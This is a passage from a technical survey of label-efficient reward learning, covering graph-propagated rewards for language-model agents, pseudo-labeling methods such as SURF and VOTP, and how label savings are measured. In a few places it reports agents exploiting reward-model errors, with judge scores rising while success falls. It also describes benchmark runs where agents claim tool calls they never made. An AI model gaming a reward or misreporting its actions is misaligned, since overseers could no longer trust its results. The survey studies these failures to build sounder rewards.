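Feng and colleagues tested RewardFlow on ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks through text commands, on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They usually sampled eight runs per task. The table shows success rates, with GRPO using only the final outcome of each run:

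| Task and model size | GRPO | GiGPO | RewardFlow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | 49.5% | 50.8% | 62.8% |
| ALFWorld, 3 billion | 49.2% | 64.6% | 75.5% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 70.6% | 80.7% | 84.6% |
| WebShop, 3 billion | 49.0% | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 65.1% | 70.6% | 74.7% |
| Sokoban, 3 billion | 22.9% | 19.8% | 49.5% |
| Sokoban, 7 billion | 26.0% | 37.8% | 67.4% |

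On questions that require a search engine, average accuracy rose from GiGPO's 42.1% to 44.3% with a 3-billion-parameter model and from 47.2% to 49.1% with a 7-billion-parameter model. The reported uncertainties come from repeated tests of the same trained model, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if training were repeated. The gains on Sokoban are probably too large to be due to chance, but the 0.7-point difference on WebShop could easily be due to chance.

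On Sokoban, success fell from 49.5% to 33.6% when each state's potential was an average over the states that followed it, instead of depending on the shortest path. On ALFWorld, the two versions performed equally well. Averaging lowers a state's potential whenever some runs went wrong after it, so a good position looks bad if most runs failed from there.

The rewards from the graph work only as a supplement to rewards for final outcomes. On ALFWorld, the 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 7.0% of the time when trained on the graph rewards alone, 59.4% when trained on final outcomes alone, and 75.5% when trained on both.

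RewardFlow removes the need for step ratings but doesn't reduce the number of episode labels. With 16 tasks per round, eight runs per task and 100 rounds, training required outcome labels for 12,800 runs. A simulator can provide these automatically, but if people had to judge success, a project would need a separate way to reduce the number of labels.

### Recognising the same state

Joining runs is safe only if the joined states are equivalent. In ALFWorld, the text may say that the agent is carrying an apple without saying whether the agent has washed it. If the task is to put a clean apple on the table, merging the washed and unwashed states creates a false path to success, and an agent that skipped the washing still gets credit. RewardFlow therefore adds to each state's description what the agent holds, whether it has cleaned or heated the object, and how many objects it has already delivered.

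Failed commands cause a similar problem. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for all of them, so a program that compared only the text would treat every failed command as leading to the same state. RewardFlow leaves failed commands out of the graph.

Dropping either measure sharply reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's success, from 75.5% to 53.9% without the added facts and to 60.2% when failed commands stayed in the graph. Both results are below GiGPO's 64.6%, so a graph with badly matched states can be worse than no graph. Careful matching also helped GiGPO, raising its success from 75.2% to 78.6% in a longer training run, compared with 82.8% for RewardFlow. Nearly half of RewardFlow's lead over ordinary GiGPO in that test therefore came from better state matching, although each result comes from a single training run.

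In the search tasks, two queries seldom return the same passages, so the program cannot rely on exact matches between states. It instead merges search results whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Feng and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.8 to 1, and accuracy stayed between 43.8% and 45.0%.

Accuracy may be this stable only because merging matters little here. At a threshold of 1, where the program merges almost nothing except identical results, accuracy was 44.2%, almost the same as the 44.3% at 0.9. The graphs also have at most 20 links, from five runs of up to four actions each, so the program has few chances to join runs, correctly or not.

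### Smoothing scores that already exist

*Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) uses a graph after a reward model has scored every answer. The policy writes eight answers to the same request. The reward model computes a vector for each answer and reduces it to a single score. Answers with similar vectors sometimes get rather different scores, and the method treats part of this difference as noise.

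Let r be the list of original scores and x the list of smoothed ones. The weight K_ij between two answers depends on the distance between their lists, as in label propagation. Counting each pair once, the method minimises

Σᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ)² + λ Σ K_ij (xᵢ − xⱼ)².

This is the trade-off already used to let doubtful ratings move, and the constant λ sets the balance. With L as the graph Laplacian, a matrix that has each answer's total link weight on the diagonal and −K_ij elsewhere, the second sum equals xᵀLx. Setting the derivative to zero gives

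2(x − r) + 2λLx = 0, so (I + λL)x = r and x = (I + λL)⁻¹r.

Suppose three answers have scores of 4, 2 and 0. The first two have a link of weight 0.5, the third has no links, and λ is 1. Smoothing keeps the sum of the two linked scores at 6 and divides their difference by 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The new scores are 3.5, 2.5 and 0.

No label is missing in this calculation, because every answer has its own score. The method can therefore reduce random errors in a reward model's scores, but it can't supply judgements that the reward model never learned. To infer missing ratings, one would drop the first term for unrated items. This gives (M + λL)x = Mr, where M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each rated item and a 0 for each unrated one. Parts of the graph without a rating would then again be undetermined.

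Smoothing raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO from 51.5% to 57.8% on Arena-Hard and from 35.9% to 44.2% on AlpacaEval. In both tests, a language model compares chat answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The score on a third test, MT-Bench, hardly changed. When Li and colleagues shuffled the lists so that the graph linked the wrong answers, the policy did worse than with no smoothing.

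As a control, they also tried moving all eight scores towards their average. This should change almost nothing for GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change in scale. The results still differed from ordinary GRPO by up to about two points on AlpacaEval, which gives a rough idea of the noise between training runs. The gains from the graph were clearly larger than this.

### Judging long runs that use tools

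A project without an automatic check might use a reward model or a language model to label some runs and then spread those labels over a graph. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built Plan-RewardBench to test such judges. In each test item, the judge has to pick the better of two runs of the same task with the same tools. The runs have 2 to 64 turns, with an average of 10.6.

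The pairs cover refusing harmful requests, noticing that no available tool fits, planning complex tasks and recovering from errors. Many of the worse runs look convincing. An agent may give a fluent final answer that contradicts what the tool returned, claim to have used a tool it never called, or repeat a failed command unchanged. About 70% of the runs come from agents working normally, and the rest contain mistakes the researchers inserted.

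Three language models scored each run from 1 to 5, and another check confirmed which run in each pair was better. Two people then independently judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement ranged from a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for refusals, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People can therefore judge such runs fairly consistently, but the kappa values don't measure how well people agree with the language models that supplied the labels.

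Wang and colleagues tested reward models that give a score, reward models that write out their reasoning, and general-purpose language models. All three had substantial difficulty, and their accuracy fell sharply on long runs. This is a serious problem for spreading labels, because step ratings are most expensive on long runs and a cheap substitute would be most useful there.

Feng and colleagues found that such a judge can give high rewards to bad actions. One reward model for agents gave 100 actions that the environment didn't allow an average raw score of 97.8, compared with 0.19 for valid actions by the agent it was released with. In another experiment, a judge's average score rose from 0.19 to 0.91 during training while the agent's success rate fell from 3.9% to 0.6%. Both judges were scoring agents they hadn't been trained on, and the second didn't see the earlier web pages, so better-matched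 judges might do better.

### The missing experiment with human step ratings

None of these four papers tests a few human step ratings on long runs with tools, and savings found elsewhere may not carry over. A person can rate a two-second clip of a robot arm on its own, but may have to read a software agent's first 39 commands to judge the 40th. Fifty ratings spread over 50 runs could therefore take far longer than 50 ratings of one run, but ratings from a single run would give the graph much less information about the others. A useful experiment would collect ratings both ways, record how long the raters took, and test the inferred rewards on tasks that nobody had rated. It should also include an ordinary reward model trained on the same ratings and, given MemReward's result, a control with random rewards.

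## Guessing labels for unrated trajectories

A pseudo-label is a label that comes from a rule or a model but is used in training as if a person had given it. Label propagation uses a graph to produce pseudo-labels, but many methods don't need one. Some apply a fixed rule, such as giving every unrated episode a zero. Others use the reward model's own predictions when their confidence scores are high enough, or match unrated clips to rated ones. Most of these methods don't require reward to change slowly over time, but each depends on some other assumption.

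### Success after a fixed time

A successful episode shows that the robot completed the task at some point, but not when. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, turned such episodes into step labels with a simple rule:

- In an episode that someone has marked as successful, every step up to time t₀ gets a 0 and every later step gets a 1.
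- In an unrated episode, every step gets a 0.

A reward model then learns to predict these labels from camera images. This is time-guided reward, which TRAIN's experiments used as a competitor.

The rule uses the same t₀ for every episode, so it assumes that success always comes at about the same step rather than relying on temporal smoothness. Suppose t₀ is 100 and episodes end 20 steps after success, as they did in these experiments. If the arm succeeds at step 60, the episode ends at step 80 and no step is labeled 1. If it succeeds at step 200, about 100 steps before success are wrongly labeled 1. The model can average out some of these errors because it sees images rather than step numbers, but the rule suits tasks that always take about the same time.

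To correct some of the wrong labels, Konyushkova and colleagues added a refinement:

1. Split both the successful and the unrated episodes into halves A and B, and train one reward model on each half.
2. Score the steps in B with A's model and the steps in A with B's model.
3. Train two new models with these scores as labels, and repeat.

Suppose an unrated episode in B ends with the block in the box, so the rule wrongly gives those last steps a 0. A's model was trained on similar images labelled 1, so it might score those steps 0.6, which becomes their new label. If one model scored its own training data, it could return the labels it had memorised. But the split doesn't help with errors that occur in both halves. If the arm always hovers over the box just after t₀, both models will learn to reward hovering.

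### Results on four robot-arm tasks

Konyushkova and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm with about 8,000 recorded episodes for each of four tasks. Half of the episodes were available for training the reward model. The simulator's true reward, which was 1 if the task was solved and 0 otherwise, supplied all the labels:

| Task | Episodes marked as successful | Episodes with step labels | Extra episodes for choosing settings |
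|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Put a block into a box | 181 | 28 | 89 |
| Insertion | 199 | 16 | 101 |
| Slide | 206 | 19 | 76 |
| Stack a banana | 371 | 47 | 59 |

The first column is for time-guided reward, and the second is for an alternative method that used true step labels for a few successful episodes and zeros for all unrated episodes.

Policies trained to imitate the successful episodes scored between a third and two thirds as high as policies trained with true rewards. Refined time-guided reward was consistently among the best methods that used only episode labels, and on several tasks it scored almost as high as training with true rewards. Refinement barely changed the best policies, but it improved the worse ones, so the choice of settings mattered less.

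The alternative with step labels also scored nearly as well as training with true rewards. Without the zeros for unrated episodes, it sometimes did worse than imitation, and even eight times as many step labels seldom made up for their absence. This may be because the labelled episodes were all successful, so the model had seen few failures.

The label savings are smaller than they appear from the first two columns, because the researchers used the extra episodes in the last column to choose t₀ and other settings. They did this by measuring how well each model classified individual steps, which requires step labels. For insertion, this took 101 episodes, six times as many as the alternative method used for training. The policy learner also worked despite imperfect rewards, which not every offline algorithm does.

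### When an unrated episode was a success

In these experiments, the researchers rated each successful episode with a probability of only 1/16, so most went unrated and their final steps got a wrong label of 0. The method worked despite these wrong labels.

Suppose the training data contain 2,000 similar images of a block in the box, 200 from rated episodes with a label of 1 and 1,800 from unrated episodes with a label of 0. The usual classification loss is lowest when the model's prediction for these images equals the share of 1s, which is 0.1. Images of failures always have a label of 0, so the model learns to predict 0 for them. The reward for success therefore shrinks from 1 to 0.1, while the reward for failure stays at 0. This doesn't change which policy is best, because it multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

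This works only if every kind of success is equally likely to get a rating. Suppose a person marks one in five of the episodes in which the arm places the block neatly, but only one in 50 of those in which it nudges the block in. Neat placements then get a reward of 0.2 and nudges get 0.02. If nobody rates a third way of succeeding, its reward is 0, the same as for failure. Konyushkova and colleagues chose the successful episodes at random, so their results don't show how much harm a person's selection would do.

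### The lowest reward for poor behaviour

Guessing zero is safer when there is reason to think the behaviour was bad. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, let an agent act at random for 50,000 steps and gave every step the lowest possible reward. Before any person gives feedback, their method, Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP), trains the reward model to predict the low reward for these steps and lets the agent learn from them and then act for a while. This changes the agent's behaviour, so raters don't spend their time on more clips of the same random actions.

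Four methods that learn from comparisons, including PEBBLE, were each tested with and without SDP on nine simulated tasks. A program generated the comparisons from the true reward. SDP significantly improved either the final performance or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 tests, and it never made either significantly worse. If SDP had no effect, we would expect at most about four significant improvements by chance. The methods without SDP had the same random behaviour to learn from, so the gain didn't come simply from having more data.

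The following final results are for PEBBLE. The first four rows are returns and the last two are success rates:

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SDP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 48 | 226 | 534 |
| Walk on two legs | 100 | 174 | 490 |
| Run as a cheetah | 200 | 583 | 705 |
| Walk on four legs | 500 | 350 | 753 |
| Hammer a nail | 7,500 | 10% | 66% |
| Open a window | 200 | 34% | 54% |

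SDP also helped when people supplied the comparisons. In a study with 16 participants, it did significantly better than PEBBLE on both tasks, with 48 comparisons for the pole on a cart and 40 for a simpler pendulum.

The method assumes that everything a poor policy does deserves a reward near zero. When Muslimani and Taylor used steps from a fully trained agent instead, SDP failed. Milder violations seem to do less harm. On the four-legged task, some random steps had a true reward close to the maximum of 1, and SDP still helped. One reason may be that the zeros are only initial labels. The reward model rescores the old steps each time it learns from new comparisons. When the researchers kept the labels at zero throughout training, the agent did worse.

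Training the model to output zero for random numbers instead of real steps gave significantly worse results. The model apparently has to learn what poor behaviour looks like, not just to output zero.

### Using the reward model's own predictions

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, let the reward model label pairs of clips that nobody has compared. SURF builds on PEBBLE and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate the probability that each clip would win. If the probability for one clip is above a threshold τ, usually 0.99, training treats that clip as the winner. The loss is

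average loss on true labels + λ × average loss on pseudo-labels,

where λ is 1 in their experiments and pairs below the threshold contribute nothing to the second average.

A probability of 0.99 requires a difference in predicted return of ln 99, or about 4.6. For clips of 50 steps, this is an average difference of only 0.09 per step, on a scale from −1 to 1. A model can reach this after training on very few labels, so high confidence doesn't mean that a person has compared similar clips.

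SURF also gets more out of each label by cropping clips in time. It cuts both clips in a pair to the same random length, with separate random starting points, and keeps the original label. This assumes that a short shift or cut wouldn't change a person's choice, which is a form of temporal smoothness for whole clips. The assumption fails when one moment decides the comparison. Suppose a person prefers a 60-step clip because the arm grasps the block at step 58. If SURF crops the clip to 50 steps, only three of the 11 possible starting points keep the grasp. With the other eight, the model is trained to prefer a clip that doesn't show the grasp.

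In the original experiments, a program picked the clip with the higher true return. Given the same number of comparisons, SURF did better than PEBBLE on all six Meta-World tasks tested, and on four of them it matched an agent trained on the true reward. On the window-opening task, it needed 400 comparisons to match that agent. This is about 84% fewer than the 2,500 PEBBLE needed, but Park and colleagues took the PEBBLE figure from its paper rather than running both methods with varying budgets until their performance matched. On a walking task, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped on their own, and the gain was largest with only 50 or 100 comparisons.

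Later results are less favourable. In Muslimani and Taylor's experiments without SDP, SURF had a better average final result than PEBBLE on only five of nine tasks. On the window-opening task with 200 comparisons, SURF succeeded 14% of the time and PEBBLE 34%. Results varied widely between training runs, so these experiments don't show that SURF is worse, but the number of comparisons it saves depends on the task and setup.

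### Nine guesses for every rating

Suppose people have compared 100 pairs of clips and a model has labelled another 900 with 90% accuracy. If all the human labels are correct, 910 of the 1,000 labels are correct. Whether the extra labels help depends on which 90 pairs the model mislabelled.

If the errors are scattered at random, about 91% of the labels are right for every kind of pair. The model still learns the right order, though the differences in return it predicts are too small. The 900 guesses are then very useful, because they cover many situations that the 100 ratings don't.

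But suppose one pair in ten compares a real grasp with a near miss, and the model gets all of these wrong and everything else right. Its accuracy is still 90%. Of the 100 labels now available for this kind of pair, only the ten from humans are correct. If every label has equal weight, the best fit gives the grasp only a 10% chance of being preferred. The reward model is then worse on the comparison that matters most for success than it would be with the human labels alone.

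SURF partly protects against this by averaging the true labels and the pseudo-labels separately, so the ten correct labels in this example have as much total weight as the 90 wrong ones. It also recalculates the pseudo-labels at every training step, so the wrong ones drop out as the correct labels pull the probability below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.99, wrong labels would remain only if they had more than 99 times the weight of the correct labels for the same kind of pair.

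The danger is therefore greatest where no human label contradicts the error. Suppose nobody has compared a grasp with a near miss, and the model happens to give the near miss a return 5 higher. The model is then 99.3% confident that the near miss is better, so the pseudo-label marks it as the winner. Training on this label can only widen the gap, because a larger gap always lowers the loss. The model's confidence rises without any new information and soon passes even a stricter threshold.

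The training loop can make this worse in two other ways. The policy learns from the mistaken reward and produces more near misses, so more of the unrated clips contain them. SURF also selects pairs for rating where its three reward models disagree, so a pair on which all three make the same confident mistake is among the least likely to reach a rater. Having raters compare some randomly chosen pairs would be a sensible way to check the pseudo-labels.

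There is some evidence that this happens in practice. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested SURF with only ten comparisons per task. On recordings of a one-legged hopper, SURF scored 9.3, compared with 36.5 for training on the ten comparisons alone. On similar recordings of a two-legged walker, SURF raised the score from 32.4 to 64.9. Luu and colleagues suggest that the hopper's reward model reinforced its own early mistakes, but this is only a plausible explanation because they don't report how accurate SURF's pseudo-labels were. In MemReward's experiments with language models, self-training on confident answers also did worse than leaving out the unlabelled questions.

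### Guessing rewards that the environment rarely gives

The same approach can be used when the environment, rather than a person, supplies a few rewards. In many games, almost every step earns zero reward. Li, Huang and Sun (2025), in *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the few steps with a non-zero reward as labelled and the rest as unlabelled. If their model is confident enough, it assigns a zero-reward step one of the non-zero rewards seen so far. Otherwise, the reward stays at zero.

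The model also learns to give the same output when the program alters a state slightly or strongly, for instance by adding noise or blanking out part of it. This assumes that similar states should get similar outputs, which is wrong when a small change matters, such as a ball crossing a goal line.

Li and colleagues report peak scores in Atari games and robotic manipulation up to twice those of methods that learn only from the non-zero rewards. These are the best scores reached during training, so they don't show whether the agent kept performing that well. They are also weak evidence that guessing labels saves human ratings, because the zeros being replaced are real measurements from the environment rather than missing ratings. Replacing a measured zero with a guess may speed up learning, but it can also change the task.

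### Matching clips by optimal transport

Luu and colleagues' method, Video-Based Optimal Transport Preference (VOTP), labels unrated clips of the robot by matching them to rated ones, so the reward model doesn't label its own training data. To compare clips, VOTP uses a network that other researchers trained on videos of everyday human activities. The network converts each clip into a list of numbers, and similar clips should get similar lists.

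Optimal transport is the problem of moving goods from warehouses to shops as cheaply as possible. Here the warehouses are rated clips, the shops are unrated clips, and the distance between two clips' lists takes the place of the cost of shipping one unit between them. All the warehouses send out equal amounts, and all the shops receive equal amounts.

Suppose a person preferred clip A to clip B, and nobody has compared clips X and Y. The distances are:

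| Rated clip | Distance to X | Distance to Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| A, preferred | 1 | 2 |
| B, rejected | 5 | 4 |

Both X and Y are closer to A, so copying the nearest label would label both good. But each unrated clip has to receive half of the goods. Sending A's goods to X and B's to Y moves them an average distance of 2.5, while sending A's to Y and B's to X moves them 3.5. The shorter plan matches X with A, so X becomes the winner.

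With ten rated comparisons, there are 20 rated clips, and the cheapest plan sends ten of them to X and ten to Y. Each comparison then works like a vote. If its preferred clip went to X and its rejected clip went to Y, it counts for X. If they went the other way, it counts for Y, and if both went to the same place, it doesn't count. With seven votes for X, one for Y and two that don't count, the score is (7 − 1)/10 = 0.6. VOTP keeps the pseudo-label if the score is above a threshold, which was between 0.35 and 0.45 for robot-arm tasks. (In practice, it uses a faster approximation that can divide a clip's goods between X and Y, so votes can be fractional.)

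This worked better than three simpler rules based on similarity, including one that copied the label of the most similar rated pair.

### Ten comparisons and thousands of guesses

Luu and colleagues used ten comparisons per task, plus 10,000 unrated pairs for the walking and hopping tasks and 50,000 for the robot-arm tasks. A program labeled the ten comparisons using the true reward, except on one hopper dataset, where people labeled them. The table shows averages over four datasets of each type. LiRE is a competing method that arranges clips in a ranked list.

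| Training labels or method | Walking and hopping, score | Robot arm, success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten comparisons alone | 65.3 | 31.0% |
| SURF | 59.5 | 51.0% |
| LiRE | 83.2 | 64.0% |
| VOTP | 92.8 | 67.6% |
| True labels for all the pairs | 92.4 | 80.1% |
| True rewards for all the steps | 93.6 | 71.0% |

For walking and hopping, VOTP with ten comparisons did about as well as training with thousands of true labels. On the robot-arm tasks, a gap of 12.5 percentage points remained. SURF's success rate on those tasks was no better than the 51% that the same learning algorithm reached with every reward set to zero.

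A method without pseudo-labels needed roughly 50 to 100 comparisons for walking and hopping, and about 1,000 for the robot arm, to match the policy trained on true rewards. With only ten, VOTP averaged higher than that policy at opening a door (84.0% against 79.2%) but lower at opening a drawer or sweeping a puck into a hole. Pseudo-labels can therefore greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed, but not on every task. Luu and colleagues also tuned the threshold for each domain, and checking which value gives the best policy would require more human judgements on a real task.

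VOTP assumes that if the video network produces similar lists for two clips, a person would judge the clips alike. This is similarity smoothness for clips instead of single steps. Luu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the pseudo-labels on seven datasets. It was between 90% and 99% on six of them, but 67% for sweeping the puck into the hole. Perhaps the network's lists barely differ between a puck in the hole and one beside it.

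VOTP's video network and matching don't change as the reward model learns, so wrong labels can't reinforce themselves as they can in SURF, but training the reward model never corrects them either. On the puck task, the policy succeeded 57.6% of the time, about as often as with true labels for all the pairs, even though a third of VOTP's labels were wrong.

Replacing simulated comparisons with human ones lowered the average result across seven datasets only slightly, from 78.6 to 75.5. The largest drop was on one of the walking datasets. Four people who weren't roboticists provided the labels for the robot-arm tasks.

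Luu and colleagues also tested VOTP on a real robot arm, using five human comparisons for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. VOTP succeeded in eight of ten trials with the banana and seven of ten with the drawer. Training on the human comparisons alone succeeded in five of ten on each task, and imitation succeeded in two of ten with the banana and four of ten with the drawer. Ten trials per task are too few to establish a difference between seven or eight successes and five. In the one failed banana run whose rewards they plotted, the model trained only on the five human comparisons gave high rewards, while VOTP's model gave low ones.

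## How label efficiency is measured and compared

VOTP learned from ten comparisons, TRAIN from at least 100,000 step ratings, and DeepMind's agents in a simulated house from five million progress marks. These numbers don't show which method makes the best use of human time, because the labels, tasks and baselines all differ. Even within one study, the answer depends on how the researchers measure efficiency.

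### Two ways to measure a saving

One can fix a result and count the labels needed to reach it, or fix the label budget and compare the results. Suppose two methods train the same robot arm, with these success rates:

| Labels | Method A | Method B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 40% | 20% |
| 100 | 55% | 35% |
| 200 | 65% | 60% |
| 400 | 70% | 80% |
| 800 | 72% | 90% |

With a budget of 100 labels, method A is clearly better than method B. But B reaches 80% success with 400 labels, and A doesn't reach it even with 800. A method that relies on a strong smoothness assumption could easily behave like A, because the assumption makes up for many missing labels when labels are scarce, but the errors it causes remain when labels are plentiful.

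The same thing happens in real experiments. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, compared ways of choosing which recorded steps to rate. Their own method is called SURE, and IDRL is a rival that looks for ratings likely to show which policy is best. The table shows the share of a simulated cheetah's recorded states that needed a rating before the policy reached a given fraction of the return achieved with all the rewards:

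| Target | SURE | Random choice | IDRL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% of full return | 0.30% | 0.36% | 2.20% |
| 90% | 0.45% | 2.65% | 2.22% |
| 95% | 0.71% | 7.06% | 6.18% |

A single figure for "labels saved" means little without the target, because the savings change with the target. Random choice needs far fewer ratings than IDRL for the 80% target but more for the other two. SURE's advantage over random choice also grows with the target, from 1.2 times fewer ratings to 9.9 times fewer. In the larger of two mazes, however, it shrinks from about 40 times fewer at 80% to 19 times fewer at 95%.

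The last few points of performance can require many more ratings. On the cheetah task, random choice needed about 20 times as many ratings to reach 95% as to reach 80%. Where the curve is this flat, two methods that perform nearly the same with equal numbers of ratings can differ several-fold in how many they need to reach a given performance.

Percentages can also mislead, because a smaller percentage of a larger dataset can mean more ratings. SURE needed ratings for 3.17% of the states in a small navigation task but only 0.15% in the larger maze. The navigation dataset has 15,000 steps and the maze dataset has four million, so if nearly every state is distinct, SURE needed about 475 ratings for the navigation task and about 6,000 for the maze.

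### What counts as one label

Konyushkova and colleagues trained time-guided reward for putting a block into a box on 181 episodes marked as successful. Their alternative used 28 episodes with a label on every step. Episodes last at most 400 steps, so those 28 contain up to 11,200 step labels. Time-guided reward therefore needed up to 62 times fewer labels, but someone had to examine about 6.5 times as many episodes.

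Other ways of counting are just as reasonable. The reward in this task is 0 until the block is in the box and 1 afterwards. If the block stays there, a person could label a whole episode by marking a single moment, so the alternative would need only 28 marks. The count could also include the other 89 fully labelled episodes, which were used to choose the settings. If both methods need them, the totals become 270 and 117 episodes, and the ratio falls from 6.5 to 2.3.

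Human time would be a better unit, but nobody measured it here, because the simulator supplied all the labels. There are a few measurements for other tasks:

- In the 20-person study by White and colleagues, a two-class rating of a short clip took about 4.3 seconds and a comparison about 6.9 seconds.
- People who drew reward sketches labelled hundreds of frames a minute.
- For Event2Reward, annotators needed about a minute to mark the events in five flawed runs.

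Either step labels or episode ratings could take less time, depending on what the rater has to watch. At 200 frames a minute, 11,200 step labels would take 56 minutes. At 4.3 seconds each, 181 episode ratings would take 13 minutes, but raters reached that speed on clips of one or two seconds. If the arm acts ten times a second and the rater watches 400 steps in full, each episode takes 40 seconds and all 181 take about two hours. A rater who looks only at the last frame could finish much sooner.

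Some annotation work also has to be repeated for every new task. With Event2Reward, the minute of annotation recurs, but people annotated the 72,592 runs for its general training only once. A laboratory that has only one task and must build the model itself should count both, while one that can download the model should count only the minute.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

Most studies judge inferred rewards by the policy trained on them. In offline reinforcement learning, this can make a method look better than it is. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true rewards in recorded data with zeros, random numbers, or negated true rewards. On many standard datasets, offline algorithms still learned good policies. For a simulated one-legged hopper, some of these policies outperformed those trained on the true rewards.

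An offline algorithm can't try an action to find out what happens, so it assigns a low value to actions that are rare or absent in the data. This is called pessimism. As a result, the policy learns to plan ahead to stay in situations that the data covers.

The other part is how people collect the data. Recordings of the hopper stop when it falls, so the only way to stay within the data for a long time is to keep hopping. The policy learns this even if every reward is zero. In a small grid world with a key and some lava, runs that touched the lava ended early, while an agent that reached the key could stay there. A pessimistic algorithm found the key with all three kinds of wrong reward, but imitating the recorded actions failed.

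The effect depends on the data. Recordings of the simulated cheetah all last 1,000 steps, however badly it runs, so a policy can stay within the data without running well. In most cases, policies trained on wrong rewards with these recordings did no better than the recorded behaviour. Correct rewards also mattered more when the recordings came from many different policies, because a policy could then stay within the data in many ways.

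VOTP's 2026 experiments show how much accounting for a zero-reward baseline can change a comparison. On the robot-arm tasks, VOTP reached a 67.6% success rate, which is 95% of the 71.0% achieved with the true rewards. But training with zero rewards already reached 51%, so VOTP gained 16.6 of the possible 20 points, or 83%. Training on the ten comparisons alone reached only 31.0%, which is lower than with zero rewards.

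Li and colleagues recommend running such controls on every offline benchmark. They also propose a number for how much a dataset helps by itself:

J* / (J* − J_wrong),

where J* is the best possible return and J_wrong is the lowest return from training on the three kinds of wrong reward. If J* is 100 and J_wrong is 80, the result is 5. If J_wrong is 20, it is 1.25. The higher the number, the weaker the evidence that a good policy provides about its rewards.

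TRAIN's experiments include a partial control of this kind. The same algorithm and data produced much worse policies when the measure of similarity was poor, so the inferred rewards evidently affected performance on those tasks.

A bad policy doesn't prove that the learned rewards were bad. Konyushkova and colleagues gave the same learned rewards to two offline algorithms, CRR and D4PG. CRR did nearly as well as with true rewards. D4PG failed completely, although it had reached reasonable scores on two of the four tasks with true rewards. The researchers suggest that CRR is more robust because it largely imitates recorded actions and uses the rewards only to decide which actions to favour.

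Evaluating the reward model's predictions directly could avoid these problems, but the choice of measure still matters. If 20 of an episode's 400 steps are successes, a model that always predicts failure is right 95% of the time. Konyushkova and colleagues found accuracy useless for this reason. Measures that focus on predicted successes correlated with the quality of the policy. Very high scores reliably meant a good policy, but some reward models with low scores also produced good policies.

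### Agents that seek out reward errors

In online training, the agent can try behaviour that the reward model's training data doesn't cover. It repeats whatever gets a high predicted reward, including behaviour whose reward the model overestimates.

Suppose a reward model is exact except for one pose beside the cup, where it predicts 0.9 instead of 0. The pose makes up 1% of the recorded steps, so the mean squared error on the recordings is 0.01 × 0.81, or about 0.008. An online agent then discovers the pose and holds it for 150 of its 200 steps, which raises the error to 0.75 × 0.81, or about 0.61. The first figure was correct for the recordings but doesn't apply to the agent's new behaviour.

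Errors that average out to zero can also do harm, because the agent tends to choose actions that the model overrates. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The action with the highest predicted reward is then overrated by 0.15 on average. If this happens at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the agent overestimates the value of its behaviour by about 15.

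*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that having few labels makes both problems worse. Widening the gap between the predicted rewards of the preferred clip and the other one always reduces the usual comparison loss, so a model trained on few comparisons becomes overconfident about them. The policy learner then adds its own overestimates to the model's errors.

Their method makes two changes. It replaces each certain answer with a probability of 1 − ε that the chosen clip is better. The loss is then lowest at a gap in predicted return of

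ln((1 − ε)/ε),

which is 2.2 if ε is 0.1. A wider gap increases the loss again. SURF's pseudo-labels, by contrast, require a gap of at least 4.6. STAR also calculates a cautious value estimate from actions the agent has already taken and discourages the policy from departing too far from it.

Experiments with language-model agents give more direct evidence of exploitation. In one RewardFlow experiment, the judge's scores rose during training while the agent's success rate fell. Online tests are therefore a stricter test of inferred rewards than offline ones, because a method that infers rewards well on a fixed dataset may still fail when an agent trains against its reward model.

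### Rescoring old experience

One defence needs no extra labels. PEBBLE, from 2021, stores the agent's past steps and recalculates all their rewards whenever the reward model learns from new comparisons. Suppose the arm pressed a block against the outside of the box early in training, and the model gave those steps a reward of 0.8. After a few more comparisons, it gives them 0.1. Without rescoring, the policy would still learn from the old 0.8 whenever it trained on those steps again.

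PEBBLE also lets the agent explore before anyone rates it, so the first clips show more varied behaviour. Neither exploring nor rescoring adds information about what the rater wants. Rescoring applies the model's latest reward estimates, right or wrong, to everything in memory, so PEBBLE also needs comparisons that cover the new behaviour.

Bai and colleagues compared PEBBLE, two methods built on it, and their own on three walking or running tasks and three robot-arm tasks. Each method received the same number of comparisons on a given task, from 100 to 4,000, and a program supplied them from the true reward. MRN adjusts its reward model according to how well the resulting value estimates perform. A score of 1 equals an agent trained on the true reward:

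| Method | Walking and running | Robot arm | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SURF | 0.550 | 0.309 | 0.430 |
| PEBBLE | 0.704 | 0.358 | 0.531 |
| MRN | 0.781 | 0.614 | 0.698 |
| STAR | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.941 |

SURF, which adds pseudo-labels to PEBBLE, did worse than PEBBLE here, as it did on some tasks in Muslimani and Taylor's tests. On these six tasks, limiting overconfidence seems to have helped more than producing extra labels. STAR's developers ran the comparison themselves, with five training runs per task, so an independent test would be valuable.

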